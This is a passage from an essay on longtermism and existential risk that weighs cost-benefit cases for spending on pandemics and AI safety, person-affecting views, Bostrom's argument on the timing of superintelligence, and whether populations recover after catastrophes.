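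They propose that the US government pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support the 0.1-point figure only by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

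To put a price on the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million as its main figure and about $7 million as its lowest. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the whole benefit arrives after ten years, and discount it by 7 per cent a year:

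$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

This benefit is 1.6 times the cost, and about 80 per cent of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley regard these assumptions as deliberately cautious. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefit is 20 times the cost.

### If the risk is ten times smaller

Many people think Ord is far too pessimistic. Suppose the true risk is a tenth of his estimate and the measures still remove the same share of it.

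| | Cautious figures | Central figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |
| Benefit divided by cost, with a tenth of the risk | 0.16 | 2 |

The sceptic should therefore accept the whole package on the central figures and reject it on the cautious ones, though even then she might accept parts of it. Most of the money would go on pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this spending is worthwhile even if it only prevents pandemics like COVID-19. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. The world has had about one pandemic this bad per century, so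 this part of the case doesn't depend on forecasts of an unprecedented disaster.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the cautious figures, this spending is worth its cost if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is about one part in 700 of the AI risk on Ord's estimate, or one part in 70 if his estimate is ten times too high.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds that even a government that gives no weight to future generations should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers. His baseline is a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and he assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. The best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. But if the risk is 0.1 per cent, his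 formula gives zero, as it does for any risk below about 0.24 per cent, because he assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, so even the first dollar achieves little. A government should still pay for any good opportunities that are cheap because hardly anyone has tried them.

### Where the reasons part

Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that it is usually better to leave the far future out of the discussion. He wrote that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and that people don't need a moral theory to care about that. The pandemic and nuclear projects that longtermist funds support mostly aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. He thought longtermists would rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful people who plan only for the next century, which is consistent with the fact that many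 people worry about AI without being longtermists.

To make longtermists disagree with people who count only the living, Alexander had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist also counts all the later generations, and so chooses the chance of preventing the war. Alexander thought nobody would ever face this choice, because no one can end a billion people's poverty with certainty.

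Donors, however, have to choose between reducing extinction risk and buying bednets. Alexander calculates that a one in a million chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving 7,000 living people, which would cost about $30 million through GiveWell's charities. He expects that $30 million could lower the risk by much more than a millionth. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, the same sum would lower the risk by only a third of a millionth. Saving each life would then cost about $12,500, compared with about $5,000 for bednets, so a donor who accepted those figures and cared only about people alive now should buy bednets.

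The cost-benefit analysis doesn't help her decide, because it uses a government's standard, and governments will pay millions of dollars to save one of their own citizens. If we count people in every country, Shulman and Thornley's package saves a life for at most $80,000 on their cautious figures and $16,000 on their central ones. This is excellent value for a government, but bednets save lives for less.

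Shulman and Thornley say that a government guided by strong longtermism would keep spending on safety well beyond what its citizens wanted for their own sake. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers large salaries to leave dangerous fields. They think voters would reject this, and that longtermists should not ask for it.

They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures come first and make later ones less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason for most people to stop spending, but not for a strong longtermist. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake,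 even another thousandth of a percentage point would be worth 100 billion lives. She would stop only because she respects what her fellow citizens want, or because she expects to get more by compromising.

Refuges are the clearest example of something only longtermists would want to pay for. A bunker that helps a few thousand people survive and rebuild would save almost none of those now alive, but it might save everyone who comes later. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade the public to pay for refuges voluntarily. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A survey they cite suggests that people can be persuaded. Only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50 per cent when the researchers asked respondents to consider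 the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent when they also told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between longtermists and other people was "very fragile". If AI progress slowed and the danger seemed smaller, people who had joined longtermists only to save themselves might leave. Others might decide that a small risk of extinction was worth taking for what AI could do for them, and try to speed up its development.

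### If new people are not a benefit

On person-affecting views, we should make people happy, but creating a new person is not in itself a benefit, however happy she would be, and we have no duty to do it. These views appeal partly because someone who never exists isn't there to be worse off. They also mostly avoid requiring living people to make great sacrifices for a slightly lower chance of extinction.

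On such a view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. This excludes more than 99.9999 per cent of the lives in the example with 10¹⁶ future people. But *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, points out that the premature deaths of everyone alive, then 7.6 billion people, would still be a vast harm, and that preventing them could be highly cost-effective. People who will exist anyway also count, however far in the future they live.

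The simplest person-affecting view has trouble explaining even why it is wrong to make future people's lives worse. Suppose a government can burn cheap fuel that will make life much worse in 200 years. Its decision will also change who meets whom, so nobody born in 200 years would have existed if it had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong. Other versions compare how well off people would be in each future, even if they are different people, but these versions have their own problems. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that the advantages of such views over their rivals are largely illusory. Many people also feel that it would be terrible for one generation to end everything its ancestors had built, whether or not this harms anyone who would have come later.

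Person-affecting views can even favour taking the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should develop superintelligence if only those who already exist count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since we will all die anyway if nobody cures ageing. To use invented figures, suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,000 years if it arrives and goes well. Even with a 90 per cent chance that it kills her immediately, her expected remaining lifespan is 100 years if it is developed. Bostrom's models also allow for factors such as progress in safety, and he concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

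Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom said in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. His result depends on superintelligence greatly extending people's lives, so it does not apply to nuclear war or pandemics. But it shows that, for AI, concern for the living doesn't always favour caution. A longtermist has a much stronger reason to wait, because faster development would risk losing 10¹⁶ lives to give 8 billion people longer ones.

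### Would the survivors recover?

Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone, and assumes that survivors of the first could rebuild. For someone who counts only the living, the second war is only about 1 per cent worse. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, accept that future lives count equally and that there may be an enormous number of them, but ask whether the population would recover.

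They divide the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe by the share of living people it would kill. For extinction, this ratio is one, because both shares are 100%. For a war that kills half of humanity, it is close to zero if the population soon recovers, but one if the population stays half as large forever. They assume that governments already allocate their money between dangers in the way that best protects living people. A longtermist with a little extra money should then spend it where the ratio is highest.

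Economists have several models of how many children people choose to have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, becomes richer and has more children, until the population recovers. But economists mostly regard this model as irrelevant to modern societies, where people have had fewer children as they grew richer. If social norms decide family size, survivors will each have as many children as before, and the population will never catch up. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh their income against the time that children take. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes time off work more expensive, so survivors may have fewer children. With standard figures, disasters that kill more than about 13 per cent of people lead to an even larger permanent loss, and those that kill about 35 per cent score highest. Alexandrie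 and Eden warn against reading much into these numbers.

They are more confident about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a war kills half the population and wrecks half the factories, each survivor has as much to work with as before, so survivors have no economic reason to have more children. Preventing such a war would then be as good a use of a longtermist's money as preventing extinction.

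This changes the verdict on an example by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, quoted in *More Longtermism* (Ball 2022). Suppose climate change has a 0.001 per cent chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity would reduce this to 0.0001 per cent. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the reduction would save an expected 90 billion lives, far more than the 4 billion people killed. Yglesias expects most people to find this reasoning odd. But if the population never recovered, the killing would also prevent half of those future lives, or 5 × 10¹⁵, so even a longtermist with no rule against murder would reject it.

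Alexandrie and Eden also describe an alternative to work on preventing extinction. Spending $5,000 on bednets to save one person, and investing another $40,000 to keep capital per person unchanged, would permanently increase the population by one part in 8 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent this way would add 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times their estimate for pandemic work. That is about a quarter of their estimate for AI, which Alexandrie and Eden do not mention. The calculation also assumes that the Barro-Becker model, which has no fixed limit on resources, holds indefinitely. But most of the 10²⁴ lives belong to futures in which people fill the galaxy. Space would then limit the population, as in the Malthusian model, so one more person today would make no lasting difference.

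Their assumption about governments is doubtful too. If Shulman and Thornley are right that governments badly neglect the largest catastrophes, cheap ways to prevent extinction may remain after the cheap ways to prevent smaller disasters are used up. A forum post on the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, adds that money spent on pandemics lowers the chance of both mild and terrible ones, so donors can't choose between them as neatly as in the model. Still, Alexandrie and Eden have shown that longtermists need an argument about birth rates before they treat extinction as uniquely important.

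### The accusations without far-future people

The concentration objection is much weaker if we count only living people. Each of the 1,000 researchers in the running example saves 8,000 living people in expectation, or 320 at Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious rate. The bednet donor saves 80, for a tenth of what a researcher costs. A government can compare numbers like these with the benefits of vaccines or safer roads, and nursing and famine relief don't look negligible next to any of them.

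The flattery charge applies almost as strongly to a case that leaves out far-future people. Anyone who would enjoy believing that she saves ten billion lives would probably also enjoy believing that she saves 8,000, and she can still think she is protecting everyone she knows. Critics who compare the case to religion can no longer cite the vast future population that Torres accuses longtermists of worshipping, but they can still cite the expectation of doom. If the reason to build superintelligence is that it might let people now alive live for centuries, Cegłowski's joke about immortality applies better here than it did to longtermism.

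The size of the risk matters more when only living people count. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a sceptic who divides the risk by ten still credits each researcher with saving a billion lives. Without those future lives, the same change can decide whether a government should pay for the work at all. Shulman and Thornley take their 17 per cent from Ord, a leading longtermist, so a critic who distrusts longtermists' judgement has the same reason to distrust this figure. She has much less reason to object to the pandemic measures, which she can justify from the cost of COVID-19.
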